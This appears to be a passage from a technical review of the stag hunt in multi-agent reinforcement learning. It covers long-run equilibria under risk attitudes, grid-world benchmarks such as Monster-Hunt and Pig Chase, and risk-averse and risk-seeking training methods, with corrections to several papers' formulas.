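Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang gave the agents in such a population an attitude to risk. Each agent compares the two actions using the entropic risk measure, in which a higher value of the parameter β means a greater taste for risk. The paper models mistakes in two ways. Under *best response with mutations*, all mistakes are equally likely, while under *logit choice*, mistakes that are worse for the agent are less likely.

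For both kinds, they proved that a trust dilemma has a single cutoff value of β. If β is above the cutoff, a large enough population ends up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which is stag. If β is below it, the population ends up at the *maximin* equilibrium, the one whose action has the better worst case. This is hare, because the worst a hare hunter can get is P, which is higher than S, the worst a stag hunter can get.

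When all mistakes are equally likely, the outcome still depends only on how many are needed, so the cutoff is the value of β at which the threshold is 1/2. In the hunters' table this is about 0.28. Under logit choice the cutoff rises to about 0.42, because the points lost by each mistake also matter. The first hunter to switch when everyone hunts hare loses 2 points, while the first to switch when everyone hunts stag loses only 1. For 100 risk-neutral hunters, the mistakes needed to leave hare lose about 68 points in total, and those needed to leave stag lose about 17. Hare is therefore four times as hard to leave as stag, rather than twice as hard as it is with equally likely mistakes. Harsanyi and Selten's test for risk dominance gave the same 4-to-1 ratio.

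Hunters with a β between 0.28 and 0.42 will therefore settle on stag if all their mistakes are equally likely, but on hare if costly mistakes are less likely. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how likely they are to make each mistake, even when their payoffs and attitude to risk are known exactly.

In the hunters' table, learning already favours hare, and risk aversion only reinforces that result. Risk aversion can decide the outcome in the game from Gonzales and colleagues, where the risk-neutral threshold is exactly 1/2 and the cutoff for risk aversion is zero for both kinds of mistake. Even slight risk aversion leads a large enough population to hare, while even a slight taste for risk leads it to stag.

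Attitude to risk makes no difference in one case, when the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang call this equilibrium *super-dominant*, and large populations settle on it whatever their β. In their example, stag pays 4 with a partner and 1 alone, while hare pays 0 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. An agent therefore gets 1 instead of 2 by hunting stag when its partner hunts hare, and 0 instead of 4 by hunting hare when its partner hunts stag. Because the range from 1 to 2 lies entirely inside the range from 0 to 4, giving extra weight to high or low payoffs can never make the first loss outweigh the second.

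This exception never applies to a trust dilemma, because it requires a lone stag hunter to do at least as well as the partner who deserted it (S ≥ T). In a trust dilemma the deserter always does better, so a designer who compensated lone stag hunters enough to meet the condition would remove the dilemma.

### Populations with mixed attitudes

The results so far are for populations in which everyone has the same attitude to risk. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang studied populations with two attitudes to risk, treating all mistakes as equally likely. In their example, the long-run outcome is a split in which the 30% who are risk-seeking hunt stag and the 70% who are risk-averse hunt hare, even though the average payoff is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone hunted hare.

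In a population of 100, it takes these numbers of mistakes to move between the outcomes:

| From | To | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|---|
| All hare | Split | 3 |
| Split | All hare | 28 |
| All stag | Split | 13 |
| Split | All stag | 58 |

Three agents hunting stag by mistake are enough to get all 30 risk-seekers to join them, but getting the risk-averse agents to join takes 58 mistakes. The stochastically stable outcome is the one with the fewest total mistakes on the easiest routes into it from the other two. The total is 16 for the split, 41 for universal hare and 61 for universal stag. With these two attitudes to risk, the split is the long-run outcome in large populations whenever the risk-seekers' share is between about 4% and 76%.

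All 100 agents would be better off if everyone hunted stag, even by their own risk-adjusted measures, because a guaranteed payoff of 4 is better than any gamble whose best result is 4. The agents share this goal and disagree only about whether the current mix of partners makes hunting stag worth the risk.

### Why changing a few agents a lot doesn't work

A planner could make universal stag the long-run outcome by retraining some members of a risk-neutral population to be risk-seeking. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang asked how many agents the planner must change, and by how much. For 100 agents with the hunters' payoffs, the minimum is 34 if each is changed to β = 2.

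The reason is again the number of mistakes each switch requires. Suppose the planner changes 30 agents, and all 30 now hunt stag. The other 70 are still risk-neutral and will join only when at least 67 agents are hunting stag, which takes 37 mistakes among them. Once everyone is hunting stag, only 34 mistakes are needed for the risk-neutral agents to go back to hare, so the population returns to hare more easily than it moves to stag. Making the 30 even more willing to hunt stag doesn't help, because they already do and the remaining mistakes have to come from the others. With 34 changed agents, moving to stag takes 33 mistakes and returning to hare still takes 34, so the move to stag becomes the easier one.

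Stopping short can do harm. The next table gives the long-run outcome for different numbers of agents changed to β = 2.

| Agents changed, out of 100 | Long-run outcome | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All hare | 2.00 |
| 10 | Split | 1.93 |
| 20 | Split | 1.92 |
| 30 | Split | 1.97 |
| 34 | All stag | 4.00 |

A planner who checked progress after changing ten agents, and again after twenty, would see the average payoff falling and might reasonably give up.

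Changing many agents slightly can also fail. If the changed agents' threshold stays above 1/2, hare remains the long-run outcome even if the planner changes everyone. In this game, that happens when β is below about 0.28. When β is just above 0.28, the planner has to change nearly all the agents. At β = 0.35, for example, the threshold is 0.46 and the required share is about 92%.

The planner could instead add risk-seeking agents and leave the original 100 alone. This takes at least 51 newcomers with β = 2, because the risk-neutral agents all remain and the larger population needs more stag hunters to reach two-thirds.

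### How long is the long run?

These predictions about populations can take an extremely long time to come true. Suppose 100 risk-neutral hunters are all hunting stag and make mistakes 10% of the time. Everyone hunting hare is the stochastically stable outcome, but the hunters would make tens of billions of individual decisions, on average, before enough mistakes coincided to end the stag hunt. If mistakes were rarer, it would take even longer. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang say that they offer no guarantees about time.

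Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang simulated two groups of 100 agents that preferred different outcomes, and found that the result switched at about the risk attitude their theory predicts. This doesn't settle the matter either, because each run had only 1,500 decisions, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a mistake at each. More than nine runs in ten would have contained no mistakes, so the starting point and the order of decisions must have determined nearly all the results. For agents that train for a limited time, the basin of attraction is therefore usually a better guide than stochastic stability.

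The population models also assume that agents meet at random and respond to the overall mix, so an agent cannot seek out partners who have hunted stag before, avoid those who deserted, or build trust with one partner over time. Most of the results cover only two actions. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang have a theorem for more actions, but it applies only when mistakes are equally likely and attitudes to risk are strong enough. For the hunters' table, it guarantees stag only when β is above 0.69, although the two-action result shows that 0.28 is enough.

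## How is the game built into a benchmark for learning agents?

Researchers usually build the trust dilemma into a benchmark by putting the hunters on a small map, where catching a stag takes a sequence of moves rather than a single choice. An observer classifies an agent as a stag hunter or a hare hunter by where its moves tend to lead.

Leibo and colleagues, who named such games *sequential social dilemmas*, listed several things that change. Cooperation comes in degrees, since an agent can hunt stag most of the time. Decisions are only roughly simultaneous, so an agent may see its partner heading for a hare and change course before losing anything. An agent also has to learn how to hunt stag while learning whether to. This makes failures harder to interpret, because an agent that never hunts stag may be avoiding a risk or may never have learned how to catch one.

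### One episode of a grid-world stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, designed a simple version that several later researchers adapted. They built it to test agents that also value their partner's reward. Two agents, a stag and two plants occupy a grid of 5 × 5 squares, and at each time step each agent moves one square up, down, left or right. The plants take the place of the hare:

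- An agent that moves onto a plant gets 1 point, and the plant reappears elsewhere.
- An agent that meets the stag alone loses g points, where the experimenter chooses g.
- If both agents step onto the stag at the same time, each gets 5 points and the stag reappears elsewhere.

The stag always moves towards the nearest agent, but it can never catch one that keeps moving away.

Suppose a red agent starts in the top left corner, a blue one in the bottom right, and the stag slightly nearer to red. The stag moves towards red. Red can walk away along the edge and pick up a plant while blue collects the other one. If both keep doing this, they are at the safe equilibrium. Red can instead lead the stag towards blue. Once the stag is next to both agents, they must step onto it in the same time step to get 5 points each. If blue turns aside for a plant at the last moment, blue gets 1 point and red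 loses g. The episode then continues for about 250 steps on average.

Untrained agents move at random, so the rewards they receive understate the value of hunting the stag. Suppose both agents are next to the stag, on different sides, and it stays still. Each has a one-in-four chance of stepping onto it, so an agent that does is joined by its partner only a quarter of the time. Its average reward for meeting the stag is 5/4 − 3g/4, which is negative if g is above 1.67. If the agents chose between two buttons instead, a random partner would join in half the time.

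The stag's behaviour also affects what the agents learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer noticed that an agent chased by the stag tends to bump into it before its partner arrives, and so learns to avoid the stag. When they made the stag run away, the agents never learned to hunt, because they hardly ever stepped onto it together by accident. The rewards for a joint catch, a plant or a lone encounter are the same in both versions.

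### Other environments

In Wolfpack, one of Leibo and colleagues' two games, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways: finding each other first and then hunting together, or finding the prey and waiting for the other wolf. Hunting alone is easier to learn than either, and agents with larger neural networks did it less often. In the other game, Gathering, agents collect apples and can temporarily remove a rival with a beam. Defecting in this game takes more skill than cooperating, and agents with larger networks were more aggressive.

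In Escalation, also by Peysakhovich and Lerer, the possible loss grows as the game goes on. One square of the grid is lit, and if both agents step onto it together, each gets 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. If one agent leaves the path after L joint steps, the other loses a multiple of L. In Tang and colleagues' version the loss is 0.9L. Counting only the next step, an agent should continue if its partner is at least 47% likely to do so when L is 1, and at least 90% likely when L is 10.

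Tang and colleagues' Monster-Hunt is the grid-world stag hunt with a monster instead of the stag and apples worth 2 points instead of the plants. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 2 points. They also adapted the online game Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can surround small, fast cells that neither would easily catch alone, but the larger player can also eat its partner for an immediate bonus. Tang and colleagues also call this a trust dilemma, although the bonus gives the larger player a greedy motive to betray its partner, which a trust dilemma in the strict sense excludes.

 

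*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) extends the grid-world stag hunt to four agents. Catching a stag takes at least two agents, who split its 10 points equally, while a hare is worth 1 point. Hunters and prey leave the map after a catch, so agents also compete for a place in the hunt.

Microsoft's Pig Chase, set in the video game Minecraft, was the task in a 2017 competition. Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche, who announced the winners, wrote that Microsoft chose it because it mirrors the stag hunt. Two agents take turns moving. They get 25 points if they corner a pig, but either can leave through an exit for 5 points. Each step costs 1 point, and a round lasts at most 25 steps. As a student team's *Summary of the Project* explains, the organisers select a "collaborator" for each round, so an entrant cannot rely on habits it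 shares with a training partner. The winner, *HogRider*, inferred its partner's type and used a policy learned for that type.

Based on the prizes alone, an agent should chase the pig if it has at least a 20% chance of success. The penalty for time can raise this threshold a lot. Suppose a catch takes 10 steps, leaving takes 5, and a failed chase uses up all 25. The net payoffs are then 15, 0 and −25, so the agent should chase only if its chance of success is at least 63%. Mob Chase, the successor described in *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition* (2019), kept the ratio of the prizes, with 1 point for a capture and 0.2 for leaving.

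Stag Hunt in the Matrix is one of more than 50 environments in Melting Pot, a collection described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). Agents collect green "stag" and red "hare" tokens, and when one hits another with a beam, their payoffs depend on the tokens they both hold. Each agent starts with one token of each colour. If an agent picks up four more green tokens, it holds five green and one red, which counts as hunting stag with probability 5/6. If its partner holds one green and three red, the first agent gets 1.17 points and the partner gets 2.33. Agents cannot see each other's tokens, but they can watch what others pick up. The game has a two-player version and an eight-player version, and in the eight-player version agents can also choose whom to approach.

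The next table treats each environment as a single choice and works out the belief threshold from the rewards alone.

| Environment | Joint success | Risky action alone | Safe action | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world stag hunt | 5 | −g | 1 | 0.33 if g = 1, 0.60 if g = 5 |
| Monster-Hunt | 5 | −2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Four-agent hunt, two hunters | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Pig Chase, ignoring steps | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 |
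| Stag Hunt in the Matrix | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |

Several of these were still in use in 2025. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trained agents on Melting Pot's stag hunt, and *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) analysed how people played Pig Chase with AI agents. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) put language models into a grid-world stag hunt. Some of the 2026 studies mentioned earlier, including *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, gave agents the payoffs directly instead of placing the agents in a simulated world.

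### Checking that a grid world is a trust dilemma

Since time and skill affect what agents earn, a designer cannot read R, T, P and S off the list of rewards. Leibo and colleagues estimated them by experiment:

1. Train some agents where cooperation is easy to learn and others where it is not. For Wolfpack, they used a large capture radius and team bonus for the first group and small ones for the second.
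2. Pair the resulting policies in every combination, in the version of the game being checked, and record what each agent earns in an episode.
3. Repeat until the averages settle. Two cooperators give R, two defectors give P, and mixed pairs give S and T.
4. Check the order of the four numbers.

The result is an empirical payoff table. Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma covers chicken and the prisoner's dilemma as well as trust dilemmas, so a designer who wants a trust dilemma must also check that R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, is higher than T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Wolfpack produced all three games, depending on its settings.

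For games with more than two players, *SocialJax* (2025) plots the average rewards of a cooperator and a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. In a trust dilemma the two lines should cross, because a defector receives a higher reward when few others cooperate and a cooperator does when many cooperate.

The payoff table in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* gives a lone stag hunter 1 point and the partner who hunts hare 0, which is probably a misprint. With these values there is no dilemma, because hunting stag would never earn fewer points than hunting hare.

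An empirical table covers only the policies used to build it. On a map, an agent may be able to approach the stag, watch its partner and retreat if the partner doesn't come. Such a policy could do better than both policies in the table, and would make hunting less risky than it appears from the table.

### When a randomly moving stag stopped the hunt

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, tested how much the map matters. They used the 5 × 5 grid, with rewards of 25 each for a joint catch, 2 for a plant and −1 for meeting the stag alone. To keep each episode close to a single choice, they froze the first agent to receive a reward and ended the episode once the other had received one too.

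They then varied whether the agents started in fixed corners or random positions, whether the stag started in the centre or a random position, and whether it followed the nearest agent or wandered. This gave eight versions with the same rewards. In each version, they trained five pairs of agents with PPO for 4 million time steps, and each agent learned separately.

In five versions, the pairs' combined reward ended well above the 4 points they would get from plants alone, but below the 50 they would get by always hunting together. These agents hunted in some episodes and foraged in others, so they matched neither pure equilibrium of the payoff table. In the other three versions, all with a wandering stag, the combined reward rarely exceeded 4, which means the agents almost always foraged.

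Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to complexity, but how the stag moved seems to matter more than the amount of randomness. Agents failed when only the stag's movement was random, but partly succeeded when both starting positions were random and the stag followed the agents.

They also call mutual foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium. By Harsanyi and Selten's definition it is not, since the rewards put the threshold at only 0.12. If stag and hare were buttons, two learners following exact gradients would reach stag from about 97% of random starting points. The empirical payoff tables for the three failed versions lead to the same conclusion (the figures below average the two players):

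| What was random | R | T | P | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement only | 15.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Stag's movement and agents' starts | 10.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Everything | 8.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.19 |

R is far below 25 because even the cooperative policies often failed to make a joint catch. The averages imply that they succeeded in roughly 60%, 40% and 30% of episodes. S is above −1 because these policies often ended up with a plant when the partner foraged.

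Yasir and colleagues got agents to cooperate only by first training them with no reward for plants and a small penalty for each time step. When the normal rewards were restored, the agents kept earning much more than foragers do. Training from scratch did not help agents learn to cooperate, even with up to 12,000 iterations instead of 1,000 and a search for better settings.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward, and it did badly in the same three versions. A single controller has no partner to doubt, so strategic uncertainty cannot explain its failure. More likely, random exploration too rarely brought both agents onto a wandering stag at once. A low stag rate in a grid world can therefore result from poor exploration, even when the payoff table is a trust dilemma.

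### What to measure

The most direct measure is how often agents hunt the stag successfully, ideally with a count of how often they meet the stag alone. Tang and colleagues counted both for a Monster-Hunt agent trained to adapt to its partner, then paired the agent with partners it had not trained with. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Partner's behaviour | Joint catches | Lone encounters | Apples eaten | Share of encounters alone |
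|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks a joint hunt | 20.9 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2% |
| Heads for the monster | 16.3 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 7% |
| Heads for the monster but avoids the agent | 14.2 | 2.2 | 10.9 | 13% |
| Eats only apples | 2.7 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 45% |

The agent met the monster alone equally often with the last two partners, but these solo meetings were a much larger share of its monster encounters when its partner was the apple eater. Even a larger share doesn't show that the agent meant to meet the monster alone, because the monster chases agents and may catch one that was trying to reach an apple. Results also varied widely between training runs. With the partner that simply headed for the monster, the standard deviation of joint catches was 19.2, which was more than the average.

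*Return*, the total reward an agent collects, is easier to compare between methods but is less informative about behaviour. With Yasir and colleagues' rewards, an agent averages 2 points whether it always forages or always hunts with a success rate of only 11.5%.

Melting Pot's main measure is the average return of the agents under test when they meet unfamiliar partners. Some of these partners always hunt stag, some always hunt hare, and some hunt stag until another player hunts hare. Hunting stag often is a mistake with a partner that always hunts hare, and it lowers the agent's return. The measure doesn't include the partners' returns, so Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring those separately.

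Cross-play reveals habits that self-play hides, but a low cross-play score doesn't show that either agent was unwilling to hunt. In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues found some pairs that waited together in a corner for the monster and others that met up and chased it. An agent used to waiting could fail with one used to chasing, even though both were willing to cooperate.

Averages also don't show how much an agent's payoff varies. For Pig Chase, *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that HogRider's mean score was 13% higher than the runner-up's and its ratio of variance to mean was 21.7% better. Some environments remove part of the variance. In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, when two agents each hold five green tokens and one red, each gets 3.11 points every time. If the game instead drew an action for each agent from those proportions, each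 would get 4 points 69% of the time, 2 points 17% of the time and nothing 14% of the time.

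## Do agents that avoid variance choose the safe action?

Agents that avoid variance usually choose the safe action in a trust dilemma. In two grid-world stag hunts, researchers trained agents to avoid variable payoffs, and the most cautious agents gave up the stag even when their partners had the same training. In some other games, similar caution made agents more cooperative because the selfish action had the variable payoff.

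### The risk-averse equilibrium

Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, wanted agents that stay safe when others act unexpectedly. They argued that an agent that looks only at averages gives too little weight to rare disasters. In their example, two drivers are each stuck behind a slow tractor, and if both overtake they block the road:

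| | Other driver stays in lane | Other driver overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in lane** | 5, 5 | 0, 20 |
| **Overtake** | 20, 0 | −50, −50 |

Suppose the other driver overtakes 1% of the time. Overtaking then has an average payoff of 19.3, and staying in lane has one of 4.95, so a risk-neutral driver overtakes. But the payoff variance is about 48 for overtaking and 0.25 for staying. Slumbers and colleagues score a strategy by its average payoff minus γ times its variance. When γ is above about 0.3, staying in lane has the higher score.

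This variance covers only uncertainty about the partner, not the agent's own randomising, so an agent can hedge by mixing its actions. For example, suppose stag pays 4 or 0, hare always pays 2, and the partner is 75% likely to hunt stag. If γ is 0.5, always hunting stag scores 1.5 and always hunting hare scores 2, but hunting stag a third of the time scores 2.17.

Each agent must also play every action with at least some small minimum probability, so that no agent can treat a partner's mistake as impossible. A *risk-averse equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other under these rules. Slumbers and colleagues proved that every finite game has at least one. A game can have several, and in a trust dilemma joint stag hunting is one of them if γ and the minimum probability are small enough, so the definition doesn't determine which animal the agents will hunt.

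In a grid world there are too many possible policies to list in a table, so Slumbers and colleagues trained a growing population of them:

1. Start with one random policy.
2. Play all the policies in the population against each other, and record the average payoffs and how they vary from partner to partner.
3. Treat each policy as a single action and find a risk-averse equilibrium of the resulting table. This gives every policy a probability.
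4. Train a new policy with partners drawn according to those probabilities, rewarding high payoffs and penalising variance.
5. Add the new policy to the population and repeat.

Because no probability can fall to zero, a new policy always has some chance of meeting an early, clumsy partner.

### Plants instead of stags

Slumbers and colleagues used Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid world with the same rewards as Monster-Hunt. Both agents get 5 points for a joint catch. An agent gets 2 points for a plant and loses 2 if the stag gores it, which happens when it meets the stag alone. The risk-averse agents had a γ of 0.15.

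The other methods trained agents to maximise average reward, and differed in how they chose training partners. Self-play used only the newest policy, and the uniform method used every policy equally often. The remaining three chose policies with probabilities from a Nash equilibrium or from one of two variants that allow for mistakes, *trembling-hand* and *quantal response* equilibrium. The table shows the results when agents met partners from their own population. The last column is the counts multiplied by the rewards, assuming the counts are for one agent.

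| Training method | Stags caught | Gorings | Plants gathered | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.81 | 2.81 | 1.19 | 141 |
| Uniform | 25.79 | 6.84 | 1.24 | 118 |
| Trembling-hand | 27.48 | 4.49 | 1.17 | 131 |
| Quantal response | 26.90 | 4.89 | 1.24 | 127 |
| Nash | 28.11 | 4.42 | 1.09 | 134 |
| Risk-averse | 0.48 | 5.65 | 19.87 | 31 |

The risk-averse agents almost stopped hunting and earned about a fifth as much as the self-play agents. The stag also gored them twice as often. Gathering plants doesn't require a partner's help, but it leaves agents exposed to the stag because, according to the paper's appendix, the stag chases the nearest agent, even one that is only after a plant.

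Slumbers and colleagues also put the risk-averse population and the Nash population into the same world for 1,000 test episodes. The Nash agents had fixed policies and could not communicate, so they kept going for the stag while their partners gathered plants. The stag caught them many times, and the risk-averse agents did much better. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang describe the same standoff in a divided population, except that here the Nash agents would have gained by switching to plants.

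It is less clear that the risk-averse agents gave up the stag because they doubted their partners. In the theory, variance means differences between partners. In training, however, the algorithm penalised differences between time steps, by replacing each reward g with

g − λg² + 2λgy,

where y is the agent's average reward per step and λ was 0.15. A joint catch then counts as 1.25 + 1.5y and a plant as 1.4 + 0.6y. As long as y is below 1/6, the plant counts for more, even if the partner is certain to help with the stag. Untrained agents catch little and often run into the stag, so they probably start below that level. Some of the preference for plants may therefore be a dislike of large, infrequent rewards. Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalises variation above the average as well as below it, and suggest penalising only the latter.

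### The same aversion on the road

Slumbers and colleagues then tested the method in a driving simulator. Two agents approached each other on a two-way road with six slow cars on it. They gained points for arriving and for keeping up a good speed, and lost points for crashing or coming too close to another car. These are the results over 50 episodes for the risk-averse agents and three of the alternatives:

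| Training method | Crashes | Arrivals | Average reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 38.5 | 11.5 | 0.97 | −4.80 |
| Nash | 39.5 | 10.5 | 0.85 | −4.84 |
| Quantal response | 43.0 | 7.0 | 1.60 | −2.84 |
| Risk-averse | 5.5 | 46.0 | 4.36 | 0.10 |

The risk-averse agents crashed one-seventh as often as the best of the other agents and earned more. They waited behind the slow cars until the oncoming lane was clear and then overtook, whereas the Nash agents pulled out at once.

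Caution helped here but hurt in the stag hunt because the best response to an unreliable partner is opposite in the two games. The drivers' payoffs (20 > 5 > 0 > −50) are ordered as in chicken, where an agent that fears its partner will defect should cooperate. In a trust dilemma such as the stag hunt, the same agent should defect. Aversion to variance works much like pessimism about the partner, so it pushes agents towards cooperation in chicken and towards defection in a stag hunt.

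Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, make the pessimism explicit. Their agents plan for an imaginary adversary who can change the partner's behaviour for the worse, but is penalised for moving it far from what the partner really does. Planning this way is equivalent to using the entropic risk measure. They studied games in which players share a reward but each player's effort lowers its own payoff, such as two robots pushing an object towards a target. In one version, each risk-neutral robot supplies a third of the force needed, so the pair falls well short. At a risk aversion of 1 on their scale, each supplies 40%.

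A robot that guards against its partner slacking off pushes harder, because its own push becomes more useful. In a stag hunt, the same caution leads an agent to hunt hare, because hunting stag alone achieves nothing. Qu and colleagues also proved that enough risk aversion rules out equilibria in which one player leaves most of the work to the other. In their experiments, risk-averse agents worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents with standard training. These results are good evidence for risk aversion in shared work where one player can make up for another, but they don't carry over to a stag hunt, which needs both players.

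### Seeking variance instead

Seeking variance might lead agents to the stag, if avoiding it leads them to the hare. Liu and Fang (2023) tested this in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, using agents that estimate the distribution of returns from each action rather than just the average. The agents add a bonus that gives extra weight to the best outcomes in that distribution. The bonus shrinks during training, so they eventually choose by the average alone. If training has worked, both agents are hunting stag by then, so stag also has the higher average return.

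The test was a stag hunt repeated ten times, with 2 points each for a joint hunt, −10 for hunting stag alone and 1 for hare. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so with a probability above 0.92, and learners following exact gradients would reach stag from only 1.4% of random starting points. Liu and Fang's theorem gives half that figure because it includes only starting points where both hunters are above the threshold. Their agents learned to hunt stag together in every round, which none of the methods they compared did reliably. One of those methods was also risk-seeking, but it built the preference for risk into its estimates, while Liu and Fang's method adds a separate bonus that fades.

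An agent that has learned to prefer hunting stag is vulnerable to partners who don't hunt it. Liu and Fang therefore also trained their agents to predict the partner's actions, and kept training this part of the network during the test. With a partner who always hunted hare, agents without the prediction task hunted stag alone in all ten rounds and scored −100. Agents with the prediction task scored 0.65 on average, which implies 0.85 lone hunts per game. They typically hunted stag once and then switched to hare.

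The prediction task worked less well in a game played on a map. In a version of Monster-Hunt with a 10-point penalty for meeting the monster alone, agents with the task still averaged −12.07 with uncooperative partners, compared with −15.03 for agents without it.

### A dial between stag and hare

Gonzales and colleagues used a single parameter, τ, to vary how risk-averse their agents were. In their experiments, a low τ means more risk aversion, but in the paper's definition of the entropic risk measure, a τ near zero means risk neutrality.

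The agents had 75 time steps on a 9 × 9 grid, with hares close to the starting points and stags in the corners. An agent could carry one animal at a time, and the agents received payoffs when they met while both were carrying one. Each got 4 if both had stags and 2 if both had hares. If the animals differed, the agent with the hare got 2 and the other got nothing. An agent with a hare therefore still needed its partner to meet it, but the partner could bring either animal.

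With τ at 0.5 or more, pairs learned to bring stags, and their combined return was close to 60. With τ at 0.05 or less, they brought hares and got about 20. Risk-neutral agents, and agents that computed a Nash equilibrium at every step, also learned to bring stags, with returns between those two. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang's long-run result implies that even slight risk aversion should lead agents to choose hare in this game, but each setting had only one training run, so the experiment doesn't show precisely at which τ pairs switch from stags to hares.

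A joint stag is worth twice as much as a joint hare (8 points against 4), but the returns differed by a factor of three. Those returns correspond to about 7.5 stag meetings and 5 hare meetings per episode, which suggests that the cautious pairs also met less often, even though their hares were closer.

Gonzales and colleagues then disturbed the partner. At each step, with probability δ, the partner made one fixed move, such as always going left, instead of following its policy. The cautious agents kept most of their return at every level of disturbance, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But this compares each agent only with its own undisturbed return. A stag-hunting pair that normally gets 60 would have to lose two-thirds of it to end up with the same return as a cautious pair that keeps all of its 20.

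The case for caution is stronger in their other environment, the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents prepare soup in a small kitchen. All the risk-averse versions performed about equally well with their usual partners, so caution did little to reduce performance. When the partner was disturbed 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while risk-neutral and Nash agents kept less than 40%.

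In Overcooked, moderately risk-averse agents also earned two to three times as much as unfamiliar Nash partners in the same kitchen. Both agents receive the same reward for a delivered soup, so the gap must come from the smaller rewards for individual steps, such as putting an onion in the pot. It shows that the risk-averse agents did more of the rewarded work, but not that the pair made more soup.

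### How hedging shrinks the room for trust

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents that already hunt stag together can keep doing so. Learning agents occasionally try other actions. If one hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, the partner catches nothing and becomes less inclined to hunt stag, which in turn makes stag less rewarding for the first agent. The paper shows that making agents hedge against variable returns makes cooperation harder to sustain, even though hedging seems an obvious remedy.

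Suppose stag pays r_c with a partner and r_s without one, and hare always pays r_h. Write Δ for r_c − r_s and q for the probability that the partner hunts stag. The argument takes four steps:

1. Stag's average payoff is r_s + qΔ.
2. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is Δ√(q(1 − q)).
3. An agent that subtracts β times the standard deviation is indifferent when r_s + qΔ − βΔ√(q(1 − q)) = r_h.
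4. Subtracting r_s from both sides and dividing by Δ gives

q − β√(q(1 − q)) = p*,

where p* is the risk-neutral threshold, (r_h − r_s)/Δ. If β is positive, q has to be above p* to make up for the penalty. The same equation holds for the hunters' table, even though hare's payoff varies there, because the penalties on the two actions combine in the same proportion as the averages.

For small β, the new threshold is roughly p* + β√(p*(1 − p*)). The formula in the paper mistakenly divides the second term by Δ, which has already cancelled. This extra division would make the threshold depend on the units of payoff, removing an advantage of penalizing the standard deviation. (Slumbers and colleagues considered such a penalty, but kept the variance because it makes the best response easier to compute.) The paper's formula also makes the effect look much smaller than it is. The next table uses one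 of Ganguly and colleagues' examples, in which stag yields 5 or −5 and hare yields 2.

| β | Threshold from the equation | Threshold from the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

At β = 1, the range of beliefs at which the agent will hunt stag shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06. The corrected version therefore supports the paper's conclusion more strongly than the original.

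### Damping the updates

Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the payoffs alone and making the agent slower to react when its partner is unpredictable. After each round, an ordinary policy-gradient learner compares its payoff with a baseline, here the average of its past payoffs. If the payoff is higher, the action it took becomes more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. The new method keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner hunts stag, and multiplies every update after a stag hunt by

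1 / (1 + βp̂(1 − p̂)).

Updates after a hare hunt stay the same. The factor is close to 1 when the partner is predictable and smallest when p̂ is 1/2. Its minimum at β = 1 is 0.8, so the damping is mild.

According to the paper, this lowers the threshold to p* − βp*(1 − p*)/Δ. But working through the condition that the proof starts from gives a reduction of

(b − r_h) × βq(1 − q)/Δ,

where b is the baseline. This matches the paper's formula only if the baseline happens to be one point above hare's payoff. If it is higher, as it may be after a long run of successful hunts, the threshold falls further. If the agent has been earning less than hare pays, damping raises the threshold instead. The method could therefore help agents keep up a hunt that has been going well, which is its stated purpose, but not help them start one.

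The paper's predictions for three example games contain further errors. With β = 1, its formula gives thresholds of 0.679, 0.552 and 0.26, but the paper lists 0.58, 0.45 and 0.26. The predicted improvement in the first game, the stag hunt in the table above, should therefore be 0.02 rather than 0.12. The paper also labels the second game chicken, although its payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

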